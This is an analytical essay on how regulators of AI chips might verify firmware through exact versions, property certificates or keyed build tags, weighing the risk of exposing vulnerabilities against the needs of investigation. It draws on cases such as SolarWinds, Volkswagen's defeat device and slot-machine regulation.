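The value of a delay depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw and how long operators take to patch it. In 2018, attackers began exploiting flaws an average of 63 days after a patch became available, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, exploitation began an average of one day before the patch, and the estimate for 2025 is seven days before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports the same 2025 estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant also found that 32% of the intrusions it investigated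 that year began with an exploit.

Other measures show attackers getting faster. The security company Rapid7 found in its 2026 report that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had dropped from 8.5 days to 5.0. It also counted 146 serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Meanwhile, defenders are taking longer to patch. The median time rose from 32 days the previous year, according to the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, cited in Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026).

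These figures support both sides of the argument about hiding versions. Before a patch exists, every build may have the flaw, so a list of versions gives an attacker little help. Once the patch is out, the list shows which machines are still vulnerable. Concealment can help only in this second period, but the period is long because many operators need a month or more to update, and attackers may already have a working attack when it begins.

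The averages exclude the many flaws that are never exploited, and they come mostly from business software and network equipment. GPU firmware usually sits behind other defences, so attackers may take longer to reach it. But operators may be slow to patch it if an update interrupts a training run.

There is less evidence on AI's contribution. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to speed up their work, and describes malicious programs that query language models while they run. But Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI, and attributed most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. That judgement predates the much more capable models of 2026. The figures above don't separate AI's effect from other causes, so they can't show how much AI contributed to the fall from 63 days to −7.

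AI could make a list of firmware versions more or less useful to attackers. If AI helps them turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack sooner, more chips will still be unpatched when the attack is ready, so the list will point to more targets. If AI lets them try thousands of machines with little effort and without being noticed, they will need the list less. The first effect seems more likely to dominate for a well-guarded data centre, where failed attempts are risky, but this is a guess.

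### How a failed check reveals an unpatched chip

Reporting properties instead of versions can still reveal which chips are unpatched. Suppose each chip reports only whether it meets a required minimum version, much as processors do with security version numbers, which a maker raises when it fixes a serious flaw. In March, someone finds a flaw in build C, the oldest of the five builds, and the regulator raises the minimum above C. At the next check, 8,550 chips pass and the 1,450 unpatched chips fail.

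A list of failures may be even more useful to a thief than a list of versions, because it already identifies the vulnerable chips, while someone who steals version numbers still has to work out which of them have the flaw. Withdrawing build C's property certificate would expose the same chips. The operator can't hide them by not reporting, because a chip that stops reporting just after the minimum rises is probably unpatched.

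A property like "debug access is off" reveals much less about the firmware version, because old and new builds can both have it. Properties that change with each security fix leak the version, and a regulator worried about vulnerabilities would want to check those.

A grace period would help. The regulator could announce the new minimum in March but keep testing against the old one until the end of April. The operator would then have a clear deadline and several weeks to update before any failure entered the records. However, the regulator would not see how the rollout was going, and an operator that missed the deadline would still be exposed. The regulator could also collect one total for each data centre, such as 85.5% passing, without identifying the chips. A thief would then know which data centre was behind on its updates but not which chips to attack.

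### Governments that already collect vulnerability reports

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened a reporting platform the same day. The duty covers products with digital elements on the EU market, which should include AI chips. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Markovic explained in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Reports go first to a national incident-response team, which forwards them to its counterparts wherever the product is available. ENISA normally receives a copy at the same time as the first team. According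 to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the national teams also share some of the information with the authorities that enforce product rules.

In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a group of security experts opposed this design while it was still a proposal. They objected that dozens of agencies would share a real-time database of unpatched software, which would tempt thieves and could be used for intelligence or surveillance. They argued that a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct a flaw just from knowing it exists. They wanted agencies to be banned from using the reports for offensive purposes, and reporting to begin only once a fix was public. The EFF, a digital-rights group that signed the letter, warned that governments might add the flaws to their own arsenals.

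The EU kept the 24-hour reporting duty but created exceptions to the sharing that follows. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the national team that first receives a report withhold it from the others if, for example, the manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours or the report contains enough detail to build an attack. In these cases, the team must first judge that sharing would do more harm than good and that restrictions on handling the report would not be enough. It may also withhold a report from a team that has suffered a breach, or stop using the central platform if the platform has been breached. The exceptions to ENISA's own access are much narrower.

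China's rule covers more flaws because companies must report even those that nobody has exploited. Since September 2021, they have had 48 hours to notify the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists fines of up to 500,000 yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation. The rule also bars organisations that find flaws from sharing them abroad before they are disclosed, except with the product's maker.

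According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry must pass these reports to China's national emergency-response centre, which shares vulnerability data with partners that include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) and called the rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso warn that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. They also found that a Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022.

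The evidence of offensive use is therefore circumstantial, though the route from the reports to the intelligence service is well documented. Companies have begun to act on the risk. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), in July 2025 Microsoft restricted the early details about flaws in its software that it gives security firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak led to a series of attacks on its SharePoint software.

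All of these reports describe flaws in products but don't list the machines that have them. Firmware records show which version each machine runs, so a government with both could match them to get a list of targets, including for flaws that the public doesn't know about yet. An operator therefore has more reason to worry about a regulator whose government also collects unpublished flaws. Keeping the two collections in separate agencies, with a legal ban on combining them, would help, but a foreign operator would have no good way to check that the agencies obeyed the ban.

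### Encryption, deletion and delay

A regulator could reduce these risks without giving up exact versions. Encrypting the stored records is the obvious first step. The Record reported that the data in CISA's chemical-security tool was encrypted and that the intruder did not have access to the keys. This protection works only if the keys are stored elsewhere. A regulator that searches its records every day needs ready access to the keys, and a thief who takes over an official's account may be able to search the records too. Encryption also doesn't protect the records from the regulator's own state if the regulator can decrypt them on request.

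Deleting old records protects unpatched vulnerabilities less well than it protects business secrets. A competitor may want months of history, but an attacker wants the current list of versions, which the regulator still has after deleting older ones. Deletion would help more if the regulator checked chips once a quarter and erased the versions the same day, because a thief would have to be inside the system on that day. However, erasing records quickly could also destroy evidence of an intrusion before anyone knew to look for it. Kutscher describes cases in which intruders went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, well beyond the 90 days for which many organisations keep their logs.

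Delayed disclosure protects against the regulator's own state as well as thieves. Each chip would immediately report that it has the required properties, and the operator would hand over the exact versions 60 days later. By then most operators should have installed any urgent patch, so the list would be largely out of date, though it would still identify any chip that had missed the patch and was running the same build. The delay needs a fixed end date, because if it lasted until each chip was patched, an operator could hide its versions indefinitely by never updating. The EU regulation sensibly sets such a limit in its 72-hour exception, which requires the national team to share the report even if the promised fix hasn't arrived by then.

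If the operator broadly trusts the government of a domestic regulator, encrypted records with well-separated keys are probably enough, and the risk of exposing vulnerabilities doesn't justify withholding versions permanently. An operator that fears the regulator's government has a much stronger case for delay. But if the regulator receives exact versions only after 60 days, it won't learn until then that, for example, five chips are running a build nobody recognises.

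## Spotting builds that should not be there

Whether a regulator needs exact versions to notice a suspicious build depends on what is wrong with it. An anomalous build can be any of the following:

- Unsigned. Nobody the chip trusts has signed the code. An H100 in protected mode refuses to run it, and if an attacker gets around that check, the measurements should match no reference value.
- Signed but never certified. This could be a chipmaker's internal test release, or code signed by a thief. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reported a theft of this sort. The chip may run the build, but no property certificate covers its measurement.
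- Certified and later withdrawn, usually because someone found a flaw. NVIDIA does something similar with its own releases. If it revokes the certificate behind a driver or VBIOS, users have to switch to another version.
- Certified, but rare or out of place. The certificate is valid, but hardly any other chips run the build, or the machine was supposed to run a different one.

A working certifier catches unsigned, uncertified and withdrawn builds without telling the regulator any versions, because the check only tests whether the chip's measurement is on a list of acceptable ones. *Kettle* (2026) describes a system for proving how a piece of software was built, in which a verifier either keeps a list of acceptable measurements for each signed release or uses a list signed by a third party. Unsigned and uncertified builds never get onto such a list, and the certifier removes withdrawn ones.

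A withdrawal only works if the verifier learns of it. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a scheme for certifying private software, issues certificates before the software is used and relies on them in later checks. If the machine that produced a certificate turns out to have vulnerable firmware, the certificate becomes invalid and the certifier has to repeat the certification on a repaired machine. A verifier with outdated revocation data would still accept the old certificate.

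NVIDIA's verifier also issues a warning when a certificate is revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which normally means a temporary suspension. NVIDIA puts this warning in the detailed claims, so a regulator that receives only the outer pass or fail result would not see it.

### The five chips on build E

In the example fleet, the certifier has approved all five builds, so a regulator who sees only that each chip passes can't tell that five of them run build E. A regulator with exact versions would notice those five and could ask the operator why they run it. The operator may be trying out a new release, or the chips may be spares that arrived with old firmware. But the operator may also have found a flaw in build E that it can use to switch off a required location check. Build E keeps its certificate, and the five chips keep passing, until the certifier learns of the flaw.

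Cloud operators use verifiers to check whether each machine runs the exact version intended for it, according to the Trusted Computing Group. A regulator doesn't know which version the operator intended unless the operator files a plan, so it has to rely mostly on counts.

A single count is weak evidence, because every new release starts on a few chips. If build E is on five chips in March, 400 in April and 6,000 in June, the operator is almost certainly rolling out an update. If it is still on the same five chips in September, the regulator has a better reason to ask about it.

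Counting also won't catch an operator that cheats with a common build. If the useful flaw were in build A, the operator could exploit it on any of 6,000 chips without standing out. An operator that knows the regulator is counting would probably do this if it could. Exact versions are therefore most useful for finding mistakes, small experiments and careless cheating. They also make it harder for an operator to pick whichever old certified build has the most convenient flaw, because a build that everyone else has abandoned stands out.

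### The driver that lifted NVIDIA's mining limit

A genuine, signed build can also lack a property it is supposed to have. In early 2021, people mining Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for games. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that NVIDIA designed its new RTX 3060 card to mine at half its normal speed. According to Thubron's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*, an NVIDIA spokesman had said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

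In March, NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to developers and members of a Windows testing programme. Two technology sites found that the card now mined at full speed with this driver. NVIDIA said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and removed the driver from its site. But copies were already circulating, and the card accepted them because NVIDIA had signed the driver, which had no expiry date. Smith therefore expected miners on Windows to be able to use it indefinitely.

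The mistake was in a driver for a gaming card, but a chipmaker could make the same mistake with an AI chip's firmware. Suppose a regulator had required the mining limit and received only a property certificate confirming that it was in place. What it saw would have depended on how the certifier worked:

- If NVIDIA certified its own releases automatically, 470.05 would have received a certificate like any other. The regulator would have seen passes from cards that were mining at full speed.
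- If a laboratory had to test each release first, cards on 470.05 would have had no valid certificate until it finished. The regulator would have seen them fail, without knowing which release was responsible.
- If the laboratory tested the driver on the wrong equipment, it could have certified it by mistake. Some of NVIDIA's other checks still worked, including one on the card's connection to the motherboard. Thubron reports that miners using several cards couldn't connect them with riser cables, which are common in large mining rigs, and had to plug a dummy HDMI connector into each card. A laboratory that tested a rig with riser cables might have found the limit working.

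The exact version would not have revealed the missing limit either, since the number 470.05 doesn't show what the driver does. But the regulator would have seen a developer release on cards in ordinary use, and could have counted those cards as soon as the news broke. With only certificates, it would have had to wait for the certifier to withdraw the one for 470.05.

### False alarms

Exact measurements also cause false alarms, for example about H100-generation GPUs with repaired memory. The title of NVIDIA's advisory about these GPUs gives a driver range ending at r550.90.12, but the advisory lists affected releases up to 550.113. A regulator that relied on the title would wrongly suspect a repaired GPU on 550.113. The advisory recommends upgrading to r550.127.05 or later, which recognises the repair.

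NVIDIA lists other possible causes of a mismatch, including a GPU left in a developer mode. Ordinary software updates can also cause false alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The same experiment found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection, so a system with many false alarms can still miss real attacks. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier can't tell from a changed measurement whether an attacker or a legitimate update changed the software. Signed hashes supplied with each legitimate update would let the verifier recognise it.

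Harmless failures can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 5 of the 10,000 chips have altered firmware, another 100 fail for harmless reasons, and the verifier flags all 105. The share of alarms that are real is

5 / (5 + 100) = 4.8%.

Most of the alarms are false even though only 1% of the healthy chips fail. For at least half the alarms to be real, no more than five healthy chips, or about 0.05% of them, could fail.

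A regulator that ordered the operator to switch off every failing chip would therefore be wrong about 95% of the time. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected, and wants nearly all failures to reflect real problems. But the alarms still help the regulator choose which chips to inspect. A flagged chip is about 95 times as likely to have altered firmware as a chip picked at random, and 105 chips are far easier to inspect than 10,000.

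Knowing the versions helps the regulator rule out false alarms. If 90 of the 100 harmless failures come from repaired GPUs on the drivers in NVIDIA's advisory, the regulator could ask the operator to upgrade those chips and test them again. The repaired GPUs should then pass, leaving 15 alarms, of which five are real. The regulator shouldn't excuse these chips without a second test, because an attacker could then hide by using one of the listed drivers. It should also keep the first report, since the upgrade may overwrite altered code.

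Property certificates would not avoid most of these false alarms. Each certificate is tied to a particular measurement, so a repaired GPU would fail the certificate check too. Certificates prevent alarms about harmless rare builds, such as a small trial, because the regulator never sees which builds are running. A certifier that approves updates before operators install them would also prevent alarms about legitimate changes, but it could do this whether or not the regulator saw the versions.

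### Why gambling regulators insist on exact copies

Gambling regulators already check whether machines run the exact software that was approved. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023) describes the process for slot machines. The manufacturer submits its hardware and software to a laboratory, which tests them against the local rules and records a hash of each approved program. In the casino, an inspector connects a laptop to the machine with a cable and has the machine hash its own software. If the result matches the laboratory's hash, the machine is running the program that the laboratory tested.

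Gambling rules leave little room for variation in machine software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the rules of general application for this part?* (2012) requires software in bingo-style machines on tribal land in the United States to be "identical in all respects" to a tested and approved prototype. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to check at every start-up that its programs are authentic copies of the approved ones, and to stop play if they aren't. AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires machines in Ontario to be able to identify the name, version and hash of all critical software.

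Regulators have good reason to be strict, because people can use altered software to steal money while the machine still appears to work normally. Nevada's gambling regulator accused the company American Coin of placing rigged slot machines at 60 locations between 1986 and 1989, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Romano contends board didn't reveal evidence*. The owners lost their licences and paid fines. An informant who knew about the programs used to rig the machines helped the regulator.

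In the early 1990s, according to Business Insider's *9 scandals that rocked the gambling industry*, Ron Harris, who wrote anti-cheating software for the same regulator, put a hidden switch in about 30 machines that paid out a jackpot when a player inserted coins in a certain order. An ordinary test of a machine's payouts would probably miss such a switch, but comparing its software with an untouched copy would reveal the change. An exact match is no protection, though, if the person who supplies the approved copy is dishonest, and that person could be an employee of the regulator, as Harris was.

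A property certificate gives much of the same protection, because it is valid only for the build that the certifier examined. An altered AI chip would fail the check, as an altered slot machine does. The gambling system also tells the regulator which approved program is in which machine, which Toms considers as important as knowing that the program is approved. An inspector who connects a cable to a machine learns only about that machine, and a program that was acceptable when the casino installed it may since have been revoked or become obsolete. Toms's employer, Gaming Laboratories International, offers regulators a database for tracking this, but the argument is sound.

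Regulators also need to know where old software is when they make exceptions for it. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Minimum Technical Standards for Class II Gaming Systems and Equipment* (2012) let certain older systems stay in use until November 2018, five years longer than planned. Commenters had estimated that replacing them could cost $46 million to $65.5 million. A firmware regulator that gave operators extra time to replace an old build would similarly need to know which chips still had it.

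A casino gives up little secrecy by telling a regulator exactly which software its machines run, because anyone on the gaming floor can already see which games it offers. Outsiders can't see an AI operator's mix of firmware builds in the same way. Gambling regulation shows that checking exact copies is practical on a large scale, but it doesn't settle whether the benefit is worth the loss of secrecy in an AI data centre.

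### Counting builds without naming them

A regulator may be able to spot rare builds without learning which builds they are. The certifier could give each build a tag, a code that is the same for every chip on that build but doesn't name it. The procedure would be:

1. The certifier chooses a secret key K.
2. Each chip sends the certifier its signed report, and the certifier checks that the measurement m belongs to an approved build.
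3. The certifier computes the tag t = HMAC(K, m). HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The same key and measurement always give the same tag, but nobody without the key can work out which measurement produced it.
4. The certifier sends the regulator the chip's identifier, the word "pass" and the tag.
5. The regulator counts how many chips share each tag.

For the example fleet, the regulator would see five tags and the number of chips with each, the same counts that exact measurements would give. It could ask the operator about the five chips with the rarest tag and, if the answer was unconvincing, ask the certifier to name the build.

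The key is essential because there are so few builds. If the tags were ordinary hashes of the measurements, anyone with access to NVIDIA's catalogue could hash each reference value and see which tag it matched.

The measurements also have to be the same for every chip running a given build. Otherwise, a repaired GPU would get its own tag and look like a very rare build. The certifier could avoid this by confirming which release the chip is running, then computing the tag from that release's reference values.

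Gambling regulators already use keyed hashes to detect altered machines. The Missouri Code of Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires machines to produce an HMAC of their critical programs on demand. Under the Kansas Administrative Regulations, a central computer can store expected results calculated from random starting values, which it replaces every day. Changing the starting value makes it harder for an altered machine to store the right answer in advance. With build tags, the key instead stops the regulator from recognising the build.

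The regulator has to trust the certifier to apply tags honestly. A certifier that wanted to protect the operator could give the five chips on build E the same tag as build A, and the regulator would count 6,005 chips on A. To allow a later check, the certifier could hand over each key some months after retiring it, so that an auditor with access to the old chip reports could recompute the tags.

If the key leaks, a thief who has the regulator's records can compute the tag for every release in NVIDIA's catalogue, probably in less than a second, and see which release each chip runs. A new key protects only later records. The thief may not need the key. If 6,000 chips switch to a new tag two days after NVIDIA publishes a driver, the thief can easily guess which driver they are running. Anyone who knows which release one chip runs also knows that every other chip with the same tag runs it.

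Tags, like exact versions, let a reader track an operator's updates over time. The certifier could change the key every month so that old and new tags don't match, but this achieves little if the records include chip identifiers, because the reader can see that the same 1,450 chips still share a tag. Removing the identifiers would make tracking harder, although a reader might still match groups by their size. The regulator would also find it harder to tell whether the five chips on build E in September are the same five as in March.

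The certifier also has to decide whether all operators share a key. With a shared key, the regulator could see that build E is rare in one data centre but common in another, which would make a few stray chips less suspicious. But a single leak would expose every operator. Giving each operator its own key would limit that damage, but the regulator could no longer compare builds across operators.

Tags therefore protect unpatched chips better than they protect business secrets. A thief would have to identify the tags before looking up known flaws, whereas a competitor could learn a lot from the sizes of the groups alone. For a regulator that mainly wants to find rare builds, tags are nearly as good as exact versions, but they don't show a build's age or its known flaws. If a chipmaker announced a serious flaw in one release, the regulator would have to ask the certifier which tag belonged to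 that release.

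## Investigating an incident

After something has gone wrong, a regulator needs to know what a chip was running weeks or months earlier as well as what it runs now. Suppose the law requires chips to slow down when their licences expire, and in September the regulator learns that a few chips in the example data centre kept running at full speed without one. An investigator would have four questions about their firmware, and the answers depend on what the regulator recorded over the summer:

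| Question | If the regulator recorded property certificates | If it recorded exact measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Which build ran on the faulty chips at the time? | some build certified to enforce licences | the exact build |
| When did it change? | no answer, if both builds had the certificate | between two known checks |
| Which other chips ran it? | any chip with the same certificate might have | a list of chips |
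| What differed from the build before? | no answer | which measured components changed, but not how |

Property certificates can still rule out some causes. If the faulty chips had a valid certificate for "debug access is off" all summer, and the certifier was right, nobody used debug access to disable the licence check. But the same chips also had a certificate that their firmware enforced licences. The certifier may have missed a flaw, or someone may have forged the chips' reports. The investigator has to examine the build to find out.

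Exact measurements alone don't show how the code changed between two builds. The investigator also needs copies of both builds, probably from the chipmaker, and can then check each copy's hash against the measurement to confirm that the chip ran it. With only a property certificate, a chipmaker could hand over a corrected build and claim that it had been in use all along, and only the certifier or the operator could contradict the claim.

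### Tracing the fault to build C

Suppose an investigator finds three faulty chips, all running build C, which is on 14.5% of the fleet. If the build had nothing to do with the fault, the chance of this would be about 0.145³, or 0.3%, so there is strong reason to suspect build C. Three faulty chips on build A would be much weaker evidence, because 60% of the fleet runs that build and the same calculation gives 22%. A regulator with only property certificates couldn't do this calculation, because it would see only that the three chips had passed.

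Inspectors who know the exact versions can then limit their search to the 1,450 chips on build C, while inspectors who have only property certificates must suspect all 10,000 until the certifier answers. At 100 chips a day, they would need about 15 days to examine the 1,450 chips and 100 days to examine all 10,000.

The regulator also has to decide whether to switch chips off in the meantime. Assume that every chip on build C has the fault. With exact versions, the regulator should switch those chips off if the harm each one does in a day is greater than the loss of a day's work from one chip. With only property certificates, it would have to switch off 10,000 chips to stop the 1,450 faulty ones, so the harm from each faulty chip would have to be about 6.9 times the loss (10,000 / 1,450). If the harm were three times the loss, a regulator with only certificates would do better to leave the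 faulty chips running until it heard from the certifier.

A certifier that answers within an hour removes most of this disadvantage. But under the zero-knowledge designs of 2004, the certifier couldn't answer, so the regulator would have to ask the operator, which may be the suspect.

The list of 1,450 chips covers only those running build C today. If another 700 chips ran it until July and have since moved to build A, someone may have used the flaw to tamper with them too, so 2,150 chips would be suspect. A regulator that erases exact versions after each check, as a precaution against theft, would not find the extra 700.

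### The firmware behind the Volkswagen scandal

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests with a mechanism called a defeat device. Regulators test a car on rollers while it follows a fixed, public speed profile. The firmware in Volkswagen's diesel engines recognised these profiles and switched off some emission controls when the driving didn't fit any of them. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

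Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), set out to trace how the device had developed. They collected firmware images (complete copies of a build) for one family of engine computers made by Bosch, mostly from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify their engines. They couldn't easily run the images, so they wrote a program that analyses the code without running it:

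1. The program finds every place where the firmware looks up a value on a stored curve.
2. It looks for pairs of lookups that use the same input on two different curves, with the firmware comparing both results to a third value. In the defeat device, the input is the time since the engine started and the third value is the distance driven, so the curves set an upper and a lower limit on distance.
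3. It extracts the two curves and checks whether a known emissions test fits between them.

They ran the program on 963 images, and it successfully analysed 924, typically in under two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device in 406, and in 333 of those at least one test profile was active. In 247 images, they confirmed that the device changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, which is one way to reduce nitrogen oxides. The program would have missed devices of other designs, such as the timer-based one they found by hand in a Fiat.

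Each image from the repair portal was named after its part number and revision, and its timestamp roughly matched the release date. Contag and colleagues used these images and Bosch's dated documentation to reconstruct the device's history. The documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no test profiles, those from 2007 contain five, and by early 2009 there are seven. Four images for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, also checked whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which is unnecessary during a test on rollers. California's air regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

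The official record would have been of little use for this work. Regulators had approved the cars based on emissions tests, and that approval, which is similar to a property certificate, didn't distinguish firmware with five test profiles from firmware with ten. The version numbers didn't reveal the device either, so the researchers needed the code. They used the version numbers to put the different versions of the code in order.

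The researchers' weakest evidence was about which cars ran which firmware image. The images didn't name a car model, so the researchers looked up part numbers in online spare-parts databases, which they warn may not be fully accurate. The archive also couldn't show what any particular car had loaded. By contrast, a regulator with exact measurements from every AI chip would know which chips ran a build, but might not have a copy of it.

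### The SolarWinds compromise

In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, before SolarWinds signed and released the software. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, so they had to know which version they had installed to tell whether they were affected.

On 13 December 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting SolarWinds software versions 2019.4 HF 5 through 2020.2.1 HF 1 (HF means hotfix). SolarWinds had released these versions between March and June, according to CISA's *Active Exploitation of SolarWinds Software* (2020). CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect them and described this as the only known mitigation at the time.

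CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* soon narrowed the list to five releases: 2019.4 HF5, two release candidates for 2020.2, version 2020.2 and its first hotfix. It does not include version 2020.2.1 HF 1, the last in the original range. An agency running that version could use the narrower list to decide where to look first, but not if it knew only that its software was genuine.

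Two of the five releases share the build number 2020.2.5300.12432 because they contain the same altered file. An investigator may therefore need to find every release that contains a faulty component. The H100's 64 separate records could help, since two builds with the same faulty component should have the same hash for it.

Each machine's history also mattered, because CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* let agencies keep using other versions for the time being only on machines that had never run an affected one. A machine that had switched from an affected version to a clean one was still suspect, like the 700 chips that ran build C until July.

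The National Security Agency then examined version 2020.2.1 HF2 and verified that the known malicious code was gone, according to CISA (2021). This resembled a property certificate, except that it named the version. Agencies that had found no sign of further intrusion and accepted the risk of keeping Orion could rebuild or upgrade to at least that version.

### Keeping exact records until an incident

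Chipmakers can use the same case to argue that a regulator needs the exact version only after an incident. Once the attack came to light, the US cybersecurity agency issued a form that required the "versions and number of affected instances" (ClearanceJobs, *Pull the Plug*, 2020). A firmware regulator could likewise accept property certificates in ordinary times, provided someone keeps records of the exact versions and must produce them on request.

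UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates and entered into force in January 2021, works much like this. The original text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, lets a manufacturer assign an identifier, called an RXSWIN, to the software that affects a particular set of approved characteristics. For example, the software covered by the UN's steering rules would have one. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer has to update it if a software change leads to a new or extended approval, but not for lesser changes, so many builds can share one.

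The manufacturer also keeps a register of the exact software versions behind each identifier, before and after every update, with hashes or similar data to verify them. It records which vehicles each update was for and their last known configuration. It must be able to give these records to the authorities, for instance for a recall. If the identifier isn't stored on the vehicle, the manufacturer must instead declare the exact versions to the approval authority, and do so again whenever they change.

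Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). They concern how manufacturers implement the identifier, according to *UN R156* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The same page summarises a paper on interpreting the amended text, which proposes that manufacturers should no longer have to declare every version change.

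A similar scheme for AI chips would show the regulator an identifier for the approved licence check and leave the exact measurements with the operator, which installs the firmware. If builds B and C shared an identifier because the change between them didn't affect the approved check, an investigator looking for build C would start with 3,950 chips instead of 10,000. This much smaller search depends on someone deciding correctly which changes matter. The UN regulation leaves the initial assessment to the manufacturer, but a company adding a steering-wheel check to a defeat device would be very unlikely to report that the change needed a new approval.

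### What can go wrong with the records

The argument for waiting assumes that the regulator will know an incident has happened. Suppose three operators each have one chip, running build C, that keeps running after its licence expires. Each operator sees a single fault and may blame the hardware. A regulator with everyone's versions could notice the common build, but one with only property certificates would see three seemingly unrelated faults and have no obvious reason to request the records. Build tags made with a key shared across operators would let the regulator see that the builds match without revealing the versions.

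An operator that expects an investigation may also falsify its records. The Passat firmware of December 2014 suggests that a company may keep cheating while it is under investigation. If the operator had to send the regulator a sealed commitment to each day's log, such as a hash, it couldn't alter entries later, but it could still write false ones at the time. Requiring the log to include reports signed by the chips would make this much harder, because the operator would need to forge a signature or tamper with a chip.

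The regulator could also request exact measurements from a few random chips and compare them with the log. If the operator had recorded all 1,450 chips on build C as running build A, a sample of 20 chips would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had misrecorded only the five chips on build E, the chance would be 1%. The regulator has to make these checks throughout the year, because an attestation in September doesn't show what a chip was running in June.

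Even honest records may be deleted before anyone asks for them. The first affected Orion release came out in March 2020, but the warning didn't come until December. According to Kutscher, many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so their logs would have gone back only to mid-September. Those logs wouldn't have shown an affected version that was installed in April and replaced in August.

Under the UN regulation, documents open to inspection at approval must remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, but the clause creating the register of versions sets no retention period. A rule for AI chips should set one. Two years would cover the nine months in the SolarWinds case and the intrusions of nearly 400 days that Kutscher describes. Operators should also save a chip's signed report before repairing or updating the chip. The SolarWinds form included questions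 about whether agencies had copied the memory or operating systems of affected machines and whether they had disconnected them.

A duty to produce records is also useless if the regulator has no power over whoever holds them. The SolarWinds directive bound federal civilian agencies, but not the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems. In its general alert, the cybersecurity agency could only encourage organisations to read the security advice. Similarly, American export officials can demand records from companies subject to US law, but may have much more trouble getting them from a certifier or operator abroad.

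Even countries that share a system of vehicle approvals haven't fully settled who should have access to a manufacturer's register. Japan has asked a UN working group whether access should extend to authorities other than the one that approved the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. Without access, a country investigating a fault in an imported car would have to ask the approving country for help. A regulator of AI chips should settle the question of access before it accepts a foreign certificate, because the certifier's government may be reluctant to help after an incident.

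For a domestic operator that the regulator can fine or shut down, I would expect these problems to be manageable.

Incidents are harder to manage if the records arrive late. On 6 January 2021, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued guidance requiring agencies that had run affected versions of SolarWinds Orion to do a forensic analysis, and set deadlines of 19 and 25 January for departments to report, according to its *Supply Chain Compromise*. A list of firmware versions should take much less time to produce than a forensic analysis, particularly if the operator already keeps it in a standard format.

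The UN regulation's clauses on producing records don't set a deadline. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* reports that CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, tried to clarify one of these clauses in 2020, but the UN working party declined because it held that guidance on interpretation should not indirectly add requirements. A firmware rule could set a deadline itself, perhaps 24 hours, the time the EU gives manufacturers to send an early warning about an exploited flaw. If the operator missed it, the regulator could treat every chip in the data centre as running the faulty build. This would give the operator a strong reason to answer on time.

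## Checking the certifier's judgement

After an incident, investigators may find that the faulty build had a valid property certificate. A regulator would prefer to catch a bad certificate earlier, but Sadeghi and Stüble's requirements for an ideal scheme conflict on this point. They wanted the certifier's misbehaviour to be detectable, but they also wanted to hide the configuration and stop challengers from linking one attestation to another.

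If chips keep running after their licences expire, the regulator has to test the certified build to learn whether the certificate is wrong. It can't do that if nobody will tell it which build was certified. The operator knows, but may have a reason not to tell the regulator, because it may benefit from the mistake.

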